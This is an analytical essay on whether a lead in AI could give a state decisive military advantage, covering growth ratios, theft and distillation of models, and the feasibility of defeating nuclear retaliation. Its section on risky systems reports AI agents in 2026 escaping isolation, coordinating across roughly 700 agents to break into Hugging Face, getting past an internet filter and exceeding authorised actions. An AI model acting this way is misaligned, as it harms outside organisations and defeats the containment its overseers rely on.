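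A lead can also widen through faster economic growth. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers an economy in which AI and robots do nearly all the work. Such an economy can build its own workforce, so its growth could accelerate, and a country that started first might eventually outproduce everyone else without attacking anyone. Kokotajlo had argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a leader could gain such an advantage without a sudden leap. If technology advanced ten times as fast as it does now, a three-year lead would equal thirty years at today's speed, and thirty years is the upper end of Aschenbrenner's estimate of the coalition's lead over Iraq in 1991. But faster progress might also shorten the lead, because AI would help the rival's engineers and spies too.

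### What the growth ratios measure

If capability doubles every T months, a leader that is L months ahead is 2^(L/T) times as capable as its rival. With a six-month lead and a doubling time of four months, close to the recent pace on METR's measure, the ratio is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. If capability doubled every month, as it might in an intelligence explosion, the same lead would give a ratio of 2^6, or 64.

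On METR's measure, if the ratio were 2.8, the leader's system could finish tasks that take a skilled person 17 hours, while the rival's could finish tasks that take about six. At a ratio of 64, the leader's system could do a month's work alone and the rival's could do two and a half hours' work, which would probably feel like a difference in kind.

If two economies start at the same size and one grows at 30 per cent a year while the other grows at 3 per cent, the first will be (1.30/1.03)^t times as large as the second after t years, or about ten times as large after ten years. The gap keeps growing only until the slower country adopts whatever made the other grow faster. If the slower country began growing at 30 per cent three years after the first, the ratio would level off at about two.

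Davidson's argument depends on accelerating growth. For example, an economy might double in four years, then in two, then in one, then in six months, with a rival on the same path two years behind. After the leader's second doubling, in year six, it is twice the rival's size. Eighteen months later it is nearly five times as large, although the rival is still only two years behind. Growth cannot accelerate like this forever, because mines, power stations and factories take time to build. Once the leader slowed down, the rival would begin to close the gap.

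None of these numbers measures relative military power. A system that can do tasks 64 times as long won't necessarily sink 64 times as many submarines. It may sink none if the sensors cannot find them, or all of them if it discovers a detection method that the weaker system would have missed. The choice of unit also affects how large a lead appears. Progress on Epoch AI's index is a steady addition of points, so a six-month lead at the recent rate is a difference of seven points rather than a multiple.

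Output is also a poor guide to how well armed a country is, because a country fights with the weapons it has accumulated. If the two economies in the example spent the same share of output on weapons for ten years, the faster-growing one would end up ten times as large as the other but would have bought less than five times as many weapons. Both would still have the weapons they started with, including nuclear ones.

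### One step behind

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that superintelligence would face rivals whose AI had also improved, not the present-day armed forces that advocates of racing often describe. In the paper's example, which numbers successive levels of capability, AI at level 30 could overwhelm a country whose AI was at level 15 but might not overwhelm one at level 29. If no single step confers dominance, the leader must be many steps ahead to dominate, and being first to any particular level is worth much less.

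In cyberspace, a state with six-month-old AI could use it to find and repair flaws in its own software before the leader attacked with its newer system. The state would miss some flaws, and even a few might let the leader do great damage. But it would be far better defended than a state with no such AI, and the leader could not be sure which flaws remained.

This argument assumes that progress is fairly continuous. A single step, such as the first reliable method of tracking submarines, might matter enormously if it crossed a threshold. An intelligence explosion could also put many steps between two countries that were only months apart, as the ratio of 64 suggests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this possibility but point out that the faster the explosion, the greater the risk that nobody controls the result. A state that has lost control of its AI does not have a decisive advantage,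 however far ahead that AI is.

### Theft, copying and published ideas

A rival can also narrow the gap without doing the research, most quickly by stealing a model's weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, where a company at the highest level could resist the best-resourced state attackers. Observers generally place the AI companies at level two or three, and moving up would take more than a few months. A company could use its own AI to improve its defences, but a rival could use AI to attack them. A thief with enough chips to run the stolen model, but without skilled people to improve it, would fall behind again as soon as the leader produced the next one.

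Distillation is slower than theft but doesn't require a break-in. A developer asks a rival's model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models, The Korea Times reported. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) suggests more simply that one Chinese model is strong because its developer, Z.ai, is very skilled and has been building such models for longer than almost anyone.

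Distillation may also copy some skills better than others. The Decoder raised this as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. This is plausible because safeguards on the public versions of American models block many hacking requests, so a developer copying them would collect few examples to learn from. If so, the leader could protect its most dangerous capabilities by keeping them out of public products, though it would lose the income from selling them. American companies have also begun to hide their models' reasoning, which makes the answers less useful for training.

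Much of what a rival needs is public. Google researchers published the design underlying today's language models in 2017. OpenAI kept the details of its first reasoning models secret when it released them in September 2024, but by January 2025 DeepSeek had produced its own, R1, and published the model and an account of how it worked. Once other laboratories know that a method works, they have a better idea of where to look. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by Brundage and Werner that followers benefit as long as each further gain requires much more computing power, because advancing the frontier then costs more than catching up.

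The United States could slow these leaks through secrecy, better security and export controls, but it is unlikely to stop them while its companies compete to sell their best models to the public. A leader that stopped selling its models would keep more of its lead but have less money for chips. A rival that gave up on copying the leader could turn to sabotage instead.

### From the laboratory to the armed forces

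A government with the better AI system could use it for spying or sabotage as soon as its operators trusted it, without building a factory. In the British and American tests, models attacked a simulated company network in a sequence of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best American models completed 28.5 steps on average, and Kimi K3 completed 17. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and a real victim can repair a flaw once an attack reveals it.

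Physical weapons take much longer to field. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that major American weapons programmes expected to take almost 12 years to deliver even an initial capability. Much of that time goes on setting requirements, securing funding and awarding contracts, and a government in a hurry could cut that time drastically. Ukraine made more than a million small drones in 2024, less than three years after Russia's full-scale invasion. But those drones were cheap, used parts that Chinese factories already made in vast numbers, and went to soldiers who learned from using them every day.

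Even a rich country at war can take years to mass-produce complicated machines. Ford began work on its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and did not reach its target of a bomber an hour until 1944, although it had a proven aircraft to copy and almost unlimited money. AI might redesign the parts, plan the production line and guide robots along it, but it would still have to obtain machine tools, metals and electricity, and then test the product. Simulation can replace some tests, but engineers need physical trials to check its accuracy.

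In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz explains why some armed forces adopt an innovation and others do not. His adoption-capacity theory considers how much money the innovation requires and how much an organisation must change to use it. Britain, for instance, built the first true aircraft carriers, but its air force controlled the aircraft on them until 1939. By 1941 the Japanese and American navies had reorganised around carriers and were well ahead of Britain in using them together.

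The United States may have a similar problem. Segal describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk while American forces were using Claude to support operations in Iran. The armed forces can clearly adopt such systems quickly for some purposes, but a government that is fighting with one of its best suppliers over terms of use does not fully control the country's AI lead. Ding's theory of diffusion raises a similar concern about the civilian economy.

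The difficulty of building advanced weapons also protects the country that builds them first. Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that copying has become much harder since Germany matched Britain's HMS Dreadnought in less than three years. Modern weapons contain so many interacting parts, made to such fine tolerances, that copying them takes the experience of the people who made them work as well as the blueprints. China obtained much information about American stealth aircraft through espionage, but its stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service about twelve years after the American F-22, and the early versions relied on Russian engines.

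A rival could steal the leading country or company's AI model in days but might need years to copy a missile defence system that the model had designed. The leader would also need years to build that system, unless AI had shortened the process, and AI good enough to do that would help a rival that stole it to copy the system. The leader's best hope is to shorten the process and keep the model secure, so that its weapons are ready before the rival has the means to design them.

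### When the best systems are too risky to use

Trouble controlling the best AI can also keep its developer from using it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without permission. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

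OpenAI had to stop again within a month. On 20 September an agent in training got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate software tools, and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

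Anthropic had similar trouble, disclosing in July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

These pauses were short compared with the American lead, and the companies chose them in peacetime. A government that feared defeat might accept the risk and carry on, though it would have good reasons for caution. An agent that attacked the wrong computers in Russia or China could start a war, and a commander needs to know what a weapon will do before building a plan around it. The restrictions applied to the most capable systems, the ones that would provide a military edge, so a state's usable advantage may be smaller than tests of its best models suggest.

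A leader that stops to make its systems safe also loses ground to any rival that keeps going. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which Qian quotes, that Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed down by more than their lead. With a lead of about six months, the United States could stay ahead through a few pauses like those of 2026, but not through years spent making superintelligence reliable enough for war, unless China slowed down too.

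## Whether AI could defeat nuclear retaliation

A state with the best AI would still face rivals that could destroy its cities with nuclear weapons, however long its lead lasted. To impose its will on them, it would have to take away that ability. It could try to destroy a rival's weapons before launch, cut the rival's leaders off from their forces, or shoot down whatever they launched.

In a March 2026 interview with the research group 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubted that AI would make any of the three methods reliable enough to use. James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist, goes further in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He concludes that AGI will not overturn the nuclear revolution,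 the thesis that secure second strikes make it impossible to conquer a nuclear power without unacceptable losses.

### What a nearly perfect strike would leave

*Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that Russia has about 4,400 warheads for its nuclear forces. Russia and the United States each have about 1,770 warheads deployed on missiles or at bomber bases, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Russia maintains largest nuclear weapons stockpile, report says* (2026). According to pimpale, the Pentagon estimated China's arsenal at 600 warheads in 2025 and thinks it could reach 1,000 by 2030.

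| Arsenal | Warheads | Left if 95% destroyed | Left if 99% destroyed | Left if 99.9% destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 600 | 30 | 6 | about 1 |
| Russia, deployed only | 1,770 | about 89 | about 18 | about 2 |
| Russia, all | 4,400 | 220 | 44 | about 4 |

Thirty Chinese warheads would be enough to strike the thirty largest American cities, if every warhead worked and could reach its target. Many of Russia's undeployed warheads are for shorter-range weapons that threaten American allies more than the United States. An American government seeking a decisive advantage would also have to disarm Russia and China on the same day, because an attack on either would put the other on alert.

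Specialists disagree about whether a strike that destroyed most, but not all, of an enemy's nuclear weapons would be worth anything. Winter-Levy said most academics think it would not, because even a tenth of Russia's or China's arsenal would devastate the United States. American governments have nonetheless long planned to limit the damage, reasoning that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. That makes sense for a country already in a nuclear war, but a country at peace that only wanted to dictate terms would have little reason to accept the loss of even two cities.

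A leader who will accept no losses must destroy every weapon the rival could use to retaliate. Suppose the rival has 100 targets, such as silos, submarines and mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying them all, the attacker needs about a 99.99 per cent chance against each.

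That standard is easier to meet than it sounds if the attacker knows where the target is. If one warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a silo, four warheads that fail independently have a 99.99 per cent chance. But if the target is a truck that has moved, all four will miss. The attacker's main problem is therefore finding all the weapons and knowing that it has done so. Missing one can be disastrous. A single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, although most carry fewer.

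### The case for a successful first strike

During the Cold War, the United States came closer to being able to defeat Soviet nuclear retaliation than most people suppose. Soviet missile submarines once had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range of the United States, and the US Navy listened for them there with microphones on the seabed. When longer-range missiles let them stay near home, American submarines followed them. A commander of the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, quoted by pimpale, said his staff could count the Soviet submarines and knew exactly where they were. A secret American study in 1983 found that, on generous assumptions, a new missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos.

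In *The End of MAD?* (2006), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press modelled an American surprise attack on Russia that assigned 2,890 warheads to 799 aim points. Submarines close to the coast would fire the first missiles, which would arrive before Russian leaders could decide what to do. Lieber and Press thought that decision would take at least 15 minutes. In 2017 they argued that missiles had become so accurate that much smaller warheads could destroy silos, with little fallout. The attack in their 2006 model depended on the decay of Russia's forces since the Soviet collapse. It also used about 1,100 more warheads than the United States now deploys, though more accurate missiles would reduce the number needed.

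The drone swarms and mass-produced interceptors that Aschenbrenner expects would need superintelligence. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale assumes only that AI will do most of the engineering work on satellites, missiles and drones by the mid-2030s. He argues that nuclear deterrence has survived because defeating it costs too much, and that a leader in AI could make defeating it affordable.

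His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other spends to neutralise it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender loses the contest however rich it is. The defender would win if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile's stayed the same.

That example requires costs to fall a hundredfold, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold fall, which would make the two prices equal. Even a tenfold fall is ambitious on his evidence. At the two space-launch companies he examined, research and development took 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales took 21 or 22 per cent. Eliminating both would cut costs by a factor of two or three. To reach a tenfold fall, AI would also have to remove most of the remaining cost, which includes materials, parts and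 technicians. Pimpale thinks it could, because the price of parts comes mainly from engineering and testing. A device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware.

He also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. If the lead is only half a year, the rival's engineers would soon have nearly the same help from AI, and its missiles would get cheaper too.

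### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks most radar and radio, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Modern submarines make very little noise compared with the ocean around them. In 2009, a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic without either having noticed the other.

Pimpale proposes searching for submarines from space. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the faint wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface, and lasers of certain colours can detect a submarine up to 200 metres below the surface. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine they found. But wakes are hardest to see when a submarine moves slowly and deep, lasers cannot see through cloud, and neither method works through sea ice. Small drones soon run out of power, or make too much noise if they carry a diesel engine. Pimpale accepts that no single method would be enough and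 expects AI to combine them, finding signals in the data from thousands of sensors that a human analyst would miss.

A navy can counter attempts to track its submarines by playing recordings of them through underwater loudspeakers, jamming the sensors, or sending out decoys. Russia and China keep their missile submarines near home, where their own ships can hunt the drones. The analyst Tom Stefanick examined this contest in 2025 and concluded that missile submarines would remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years. Pimpale answers that AI might give one side many years of progress that the other lacked.

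Fearon mentions a suggestion by Andrew Lim that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai respectively. By Pimpale's figures, a one-megaton depth charge can destroy a submarine within 2.25 miles, so a little over 100 would cover Lake Qinghai. Lake Superior would be safer, because covering it would take about 2,000.

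### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry long-range missiles on large trucks. These are easier to find than submarines, and AI is well suited to searching satellite pictures for them. Half an hour after a satellite last saw it, a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. If another satellite passed after three minutes, the area to search would be only about 13 square kilometres. The United States plans a set of radar satellites that could track moving vehicles, with the first launch in 2028. pimpale thinks a network able to follow trucks across a whole country needs no AI advantage.

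A government has cheap ways to make the truck harder to find. Driving twice as fast makes the search area four times as large. Metal mesh over a road blocks radar, and cloth over the mesh blocks cameras. Other trucks can serve as decoys. Pimpale estimates that a government could do all this within months.

The attacker could then use lasers to look for exhaust fumes escaping through the mesh, and the defender could seal the tunnels or run the trucks on electricity. Pimpale points out that this would turn a cheap, mobile force into an expensive, fixed one, though that force might still be a deterrent. Under an American plan of about 1980, crews would have moved 200 missiles secretly among 4,600 shelters, and an attacker would have had to hit every shelter to be sure of destroying all the missiles.

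In peacetime both countries keep their launchers in garrisons, whose positions other governments know, instead of sending them on patrol. Pimpale therefore considers a surprise attack during peacetime the most feasible kind. But an attacker would need months to prepare, and a single leak or an unusual pattern of submarine movements could prompt the target country to move its launchers onto the roads.

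### Disabling command systems

A government that detected an attack early enough might fire its missiles before the attacker's warheads landed, a policy called launch on warning. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates in *World nuclear forces* that the nuclear powers together keep 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high-alert missiles. Sensors would have to detect the attack, leaders choose a response, and crews receive valid orders, all within about 30 minutes if the missiles came from the other side of the world. Missiles fired on a low path from a nearby submarine could arrive in ten minutes.

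pimpale thinks an attacker could delay a response beyond that by jamming radios, hacking warning systems or killing the leaders, and that most of this needs no AI. Hacking is where AI would help most. SIPRI finds that machine learning already contributes to many nuclear command systems, which may give an attacker with better AI more weaknesses to exploit.

Governments keep many of these networks physically separate from the internet. The Stuxnet worm still got into an isolated Iranian nuclear plant and damaged its centrifuges, so separation does not protect a network completely. But the attacker would have to stay hidden inside the network until the day of the attack, and any sign of an intrusion could look like the start of a war. The American command system alone has more than 150 parts, Lalwani said, and some states' bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, where they could survive a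 direct nuclear hit.

Fearon's main objection is that any disruption to communications would be temporary. Unless the attacker also destroyed the weapons or overthrew the government, crews could retaliate once they had repaired their links. They might not need to wait for repairs if they already had instructions. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter with the prime minister's instructions in case the country has been destroyed. Pimpale accepts that an attacker would still have to find the weapons, so a cyberattack would mainly give the attacker more time for the rest of the operation.

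### Missile defence

The strike would not have to destroy every missile if the attacker could shoot down those that survived. The United States now has 44 interceptors to defend the country against long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of hitting. Four of them would have a 96 per cent chance of stopping one missile. But if the 30 surviving Chinese warheads all arrived separately, the defence could aim two interceptors at 14 of them and only one at the other 16, and about ten would get through.

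To be 99 per cent sure of stopping all 30 warheads, the United States would need about ten interceptors for each, or 300, which is affordable. But if each warhead came with ten indistinguishable decoys, the number would rise to 3,300. AI might learn to recognise the decoys, but it would have to learn from a rival's missile tests, and Winter-Levy pointed out that the rival could alter those tests to mislead it. He also cited a possible cost of around $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might block North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

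Pimpale's solution is to put about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, so that enough are always near any launch site to hit missiles as they rise. This would catch most missiles before they release their decoys. In his example, the interceptors would cost $1 trillion at $10 million each, $100 billion if costs fell tenfold, and $10 billion if they fell a hundredfold, excluding the cost of launching them. His claim that a superpower could afford them therefore depends heavily on how much AI cuts costs. A rival would also see the interceptors going up, and could attack some of them or launch many missiles at once through the same gap in coverage.

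Even perfect missile defence would stop only missiles. A state could release nuclear-armed underwater drones near a port, or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country. Fearon compares this to drug smuggling, which governments have never managed to stop, and notes that Ukraine hid drones deep inside Russia before using them against Russian airfields. Pimpale points out that each additional hidden bomb raises the risk that someone will find one. But a state would not need many, because the attacker could not be sure it had found them all.

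### An operation nobody can rehearse

All these tasks would have to succeed within minutes of each other. Fearon stresses that a disarming strike would involve thousands of steps by people and machines, and that nobody could test the whole operation. An air traffic system is also very complicated, but its managers see it work every day and can correct its faults. The attacker could only run simulations based on assumptions about the things the rival was trying to hide. Fearon does not see how even AGI could calculate a trustworthy probability of success.

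This objection is stronger for some parts of the attack than for others. An attacker can practise tracking a rival's submarines for years and check its results when the submarines return to port. It can also test its missiles against copies of silos. But it cannot learn from any exercise how the rival's forces would behave under attack, or whether the rival has a second set of codes or weapons that the attacker has never seen.

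Edward Geist, a researcher at the think tank RAND, argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that part of the attacker's task may be impossible, namely combining data from many sensors and deciding which signals belong to real weapons. As Fearon reports the argument, results in computer science imply that no computer, however advanced, could do this well enough for a disarming strike. Winter-Levy was not sure he would make so strong a claim. Results of this kind usually show that no method can quickly solve every version of a problem, and many versions that come up in practice are much easier. But a defender can make the attacker's version hard by adding decoys and changing how its forces move.

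Fearon also recommends random movement. If a commander picks a launcher's route by tossing a coin in a closed room, no AI can predict the result. A satellite overhead could still see which way the launcher went, so random movement works best when mesh, cloud or darkness hides the launcher.

### When one discovery exposes many targets

The calculation that gave the attacker a 37 per cent chance of success assumed that the outcome for each target was independent of the others. Pimpale's plan depends on those outcomes being linked, since it would use the same radar satellites to find both submarines and mobile launchers. A single method of detection, or a single flaw in a command network, could expose many weapons at once.

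Suppose a new tracking method has a 90 per cent chance of working, and that if it works, the attacker has a 99.99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 targets. In the remaining 10 per cent of cases, the rival has found a way to fool it, and half of the targets survive. On average, each target has a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed. If the targets' fates were independent, the attacker would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of destroying all 100. Because their fates all depend on whether the same method works, the chance is 89 per cent.

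Sceptics who multiply probabilities as if the outcome for each target were independent can therefore make a disarming strike look far harder than it is. But the shared method also makes failure much worse. The attacker has a one-in-ten chance of facing 50 surviving targets, enough to destroy it as a country, whereas it would usually face only a handful if the outcomes were independent. More warheads would not help, because they would all rely on the same mistaken information.

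The attacker's decision would then depend on how sure it was of that 90 per cent. Agreement between several independent kinds of sensor would be good evidence. A rival that suspected the attacker was comparing sensors would try to fool them all, or would hide some weapons completely.

### How long a rival might be exposed

A disarming strike would only have to be possible briefly, while the leader's ability to find weapons improved faster than the rival could hide them. Winter-Levy thinks such periods of vulnerability could open even if AI progressed gradually, because governments are sometimes slow to respond. The Soviet navy, for example, took years to adapt while American forces were following its submarines.

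pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough AI lead could build a network for tracking submarines in two to four years, and be ready for a disarming strike in two to five. New submarines would take the defender at least five to seven years, even with extremely advanced AI. If the defender had to redesign its fleet, it would lose that race. But it could put covers over its roads and decoys in the water much sooner.

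The American lead of about half a year is also much shorter than the two to five years the attacker would need to build the satellites and weapons. China would have equally good AI before the attack was ready, unless progress became fast enough to finish them in half a year. An intelligence explosion would probably speed up design work more than satellite launches.

Software poses the greatest risk of surprise. Winter-Levy noted that if AI suddenly became much better at interpreting data that American satellites and microphones already collect, Russia and China might not know. Mass production of interceptors would give them far more warning. Such an improvement in data analysis might expose road-mobile launchers, but it seems less likely to expose every submarine, because there may be no useful data from many parts of the ocean.

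Russia's reaction to American missile defence shows that it is willing to adapt, but also that new weapons arrive slowly. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had restricted both countries' defences. Fearon thinks the withdrawal contributed to Russia's work on weapons that could get past American defences. One is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean by itself, which Vladimir Putin described publicly in 2018. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* reports disagreement over whether it exists and how close it is to deployment. In December 2019, more than 17 years after the withdrawal, Russia declared its first Avangard, a warhead that glides and manoeuvres at very high speed, ready for service. Kristensen and Korda expect further delays to the wider programme replacing Russia's Soviet-era weapons.

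Russia began preparing to counter better American missile defences long before they existed, so a country leading in AI could not count on facing only the weapons its rival had when the lead began. Russia's record does not show how fast it could move in an emergency, because it had no need to hurry. A few dozen American interceptors could never have stopped its existing missiles.

A government that fears a disarming strike can better protect its ability to retaliate without building new weapons. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and showed that its rockets could reach America, the United States began keeping some of its nuclear bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. Russia and China could send more submarines to sea and move their launchers out of garrison within days or weeks. Russia could also put more warheads on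 its existing missiles. The New START treaty, which limited it to 1,550 deployed warheads, expired in February 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, Russian officials said they would keep to the treaty's central limits if the United States did. Dispersing forces and adding warheads would make a disarming strike harder but would also increase the risk of an accident.

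### Arguing about unlimited powers

Supporters of the premise can answer every countermeasure by imagining a more capable AI. Fearon calls this "Calvinball", after the game in *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. For example, a government could isolate its network from an AI that can break into any network, but supporters can then imagine an AI that also brainwashes or blackmails the people who run it. Fearon admits he has no answer to that, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be anyone's main worry. He argues that if AI could do anything, the only rational policy would be to destroy all research into such AI everywhere. He adds that it would make no sense to race for powers so great that nobody could trust even their own government with them.

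He prefers to ask what no intelligence could do, and answers that none could break the laws of physics, predict a coin toss in a room it could not observe, or forecast the details of a war from information that did not exist yet. He is right that a policy debate needs some limits, and these are sound.

They don't rule out much, however. A submarine disturbs the water, warms it and distorts the magnetic field around it, so no law of physics prevents finding one. Pimpale also raises the possibility of detecting neutrinos, particles that a submarine's reactor emits and no shield can stop, though he concedes that a practical detector is speculative. Not knowing what superintelligence could do is a reason to doubt confident predictions of failure as well as of success. Fearon concludes that AGI "will not" overturn the nuclear revolution, which is a stronger claim than he makes in most of his chapter,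 where he calls a disarming strike unlikely and openly presents several of his judgements as guesses.

But ignorance hinders the attacker more than the defender. Doubt about whether it could prevent nuclear retaliation is enough to deter an attacker, so an unforeseen method would have to work, and the people ordering the attack would have to be convinced beforehand that it would. Lalwani asked her listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. If no human could follow the system's reasoning, the president would have to risk the country's cities on the system being right. A government might learn to trust such a system after years of checking its predictions against what the government could observe itself, but its rivals would also have those years to respond.

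## What a lead wins when nuclear retaliation survives

A country that led in AI but could not trust it to find every enemy warhead could still use it to win smaller wars, read its rivals' messages, sell other countries what they needed and attract allies. How much of this a nuclear-armed rival would tolerate depends mostly on what it stands to lose.

| What the leader seeks | What the rival would lose | Likely outcome while the rival can retaliate |
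|---|---|---|
| Better terms of trade | Some income | The leader often succeeds |
| The loyalty of third countries | Influence | The leader often succeeds |
| Victory over territory outside the rival's borders | Prestige and position, sometimes much more | Depends on who cares more |
| The rival's disarmament or a new government there | Its security or its regime | The rival refuses |

Only a decisive advantage would overcome the refusal in the last row. The other kinds of gains would be significant, and a leader might make many of them.

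### Deterrence and compellence

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why it is usually easier to stop a state from acting than to make it change course. A state can deter by announcing what it will fight over, putting troops in the way and waiting. To compel, it has to act first, set a deadline and keep up the pressure until the other side gives in. The target must back down in public and needs some reason to think that giving in won't bring another demand. In 1990 the United Nations gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave Kuwait. Iraq stayed even though far stronger forces were gathering against it, and the coalition had to drive it out.

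Schelling also described how nuclear weapons changed the power to hurt. An army once had to defeat the enemy's army before it could do its worst to the enemy's civilians. A state with nuclear missiles can destroy its enemy's cities even while its own army is losing, so it can still answer a demand on a vital matter by threatening them.

In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match. The stronger wrestler can throw the weaker one even if the weaker one cares far more about winning. A crisis between states that can both retaliate is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war or using a few nuclear weapons. The side with the weaker army can keep bidding after it has lost on the battlefield. The balance of interests therefore matters at least as much as the balance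 of forces. Kim Jong Un, for example, probably cares more about staying in power than any American president cares about removing him.

Leaders can make such bids without deciding to start a nuclear war. They can put forces on alert or send warships into the other side's path, knowing that events might get out of control.

A simple model shows what a stronger military position could add. Suppose a state that stands firm wins something worth V if there is no war, and loses C if there is one. Backing down gains and costs it nothing. If p is the probability of war, standing firm is worthwhile while (1 − p)V is greater than pC, so the highest risk the state will accept is

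p* = V / (V + C).

Suppose a nuclear war would do each side 100 units of damage. A rival that values the disputed issue at 20 units would accept a risk of war of up to about 17 per cent rather than concede. A leader that values it at only 2 would accept up to about 2 per cent. If AI-designed defences halved the leader's losses in a war, its limit would rise to about 4 per cent. The defences would have to prevent nine-tenths of the damage to the leader for its limit to match the rival's. But if both sides valued the issue at 2, halving the leader's losses would make its limit nearly twice the rival's.

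Partial protection against nuclear retaliation is most useful in disputes that matter about equally to both sides, and much less useful against a government whose survival is at stake. Neither side knows how much risk the other will accept, so each may keep raising the risk in the belief that the other is about to back down.

### What nuclear superiority has won

Political scientists have tried to measure whether the stronger nuclear power gets its way. Matthew Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argued that a state with the larger arsenal expects to fare better in a nuclear war and so will run a greater risk of one. He studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001, counting each pair of opponents once from each side, for a total of 52 observations. States with the larger arsenal won a little over half the time, and states with the smaller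 one about 15 per cent of the time. The relationship held when he controlled for conventional strength and for how states get into nuclear crises.

*The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a later chapter by Kroenig on the same 52 observations, estimates that states with nuclear superiority were over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals than inferior states. That estimate depends on his statistical adjustments, since the raw success rates differ by a factor of three to four.

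Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached the opposite conclusion in the same issue of *International Organization*. They studied 210 threats from 1918 to 2001 in which one state demanded that another change something or face military force. Nuclear states succeeded about 20 per cent of the time and other states about 32 per cent. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) then debated both articles with Kroenig in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority* on the blog Duck of Minerva.

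| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 52 observations of nuclear states in crises with each other | 210 compellent threats by any state |
| Comparison | Larger arsenal with smaller | Nuclear states with non-nuclear ones |
| Success | The state achieved its basic goals | The target gave in to the demand |
| Success rates | About 54% and 15% | About 20% and 32% |

Both results could be right, because the researchers asked different questions. In November 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin, and they stayed. A researcher asking whether each side achieved its goals can count this as a success for the United States, which had many more nuclear weapons, while one studying compellence would count only a failed Soviet threat. Nuclear superiority might help a state refuse demands without helping it impose them.

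The choice of cases also biases each result. Most of the threats in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data did not involve two nuclear powers, and many concerned matters too small for anyone to think of nuclear weapons. If weaker states often give way to a nuclear power before it makes an explicit threat, the data omit the easiest successes. Kroenig's cases are closer to an AI leader facing Russia or China, but his 52 observations come from only 20 crises and are far from independent. The United States had nuclear superiority in many of them, but it also had the stronger navy and richer allies. With so few crises, judging the winner of two or three differently could noticeably change the result.

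Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, found that statistical studies conflict on whether nuclear superiority brings much benefit, while historical case studies have mostly supported the older view that it brings little. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) attributes the conflicting findings to differences in how crises work, which make the results depend on the cases, the model and the coding.

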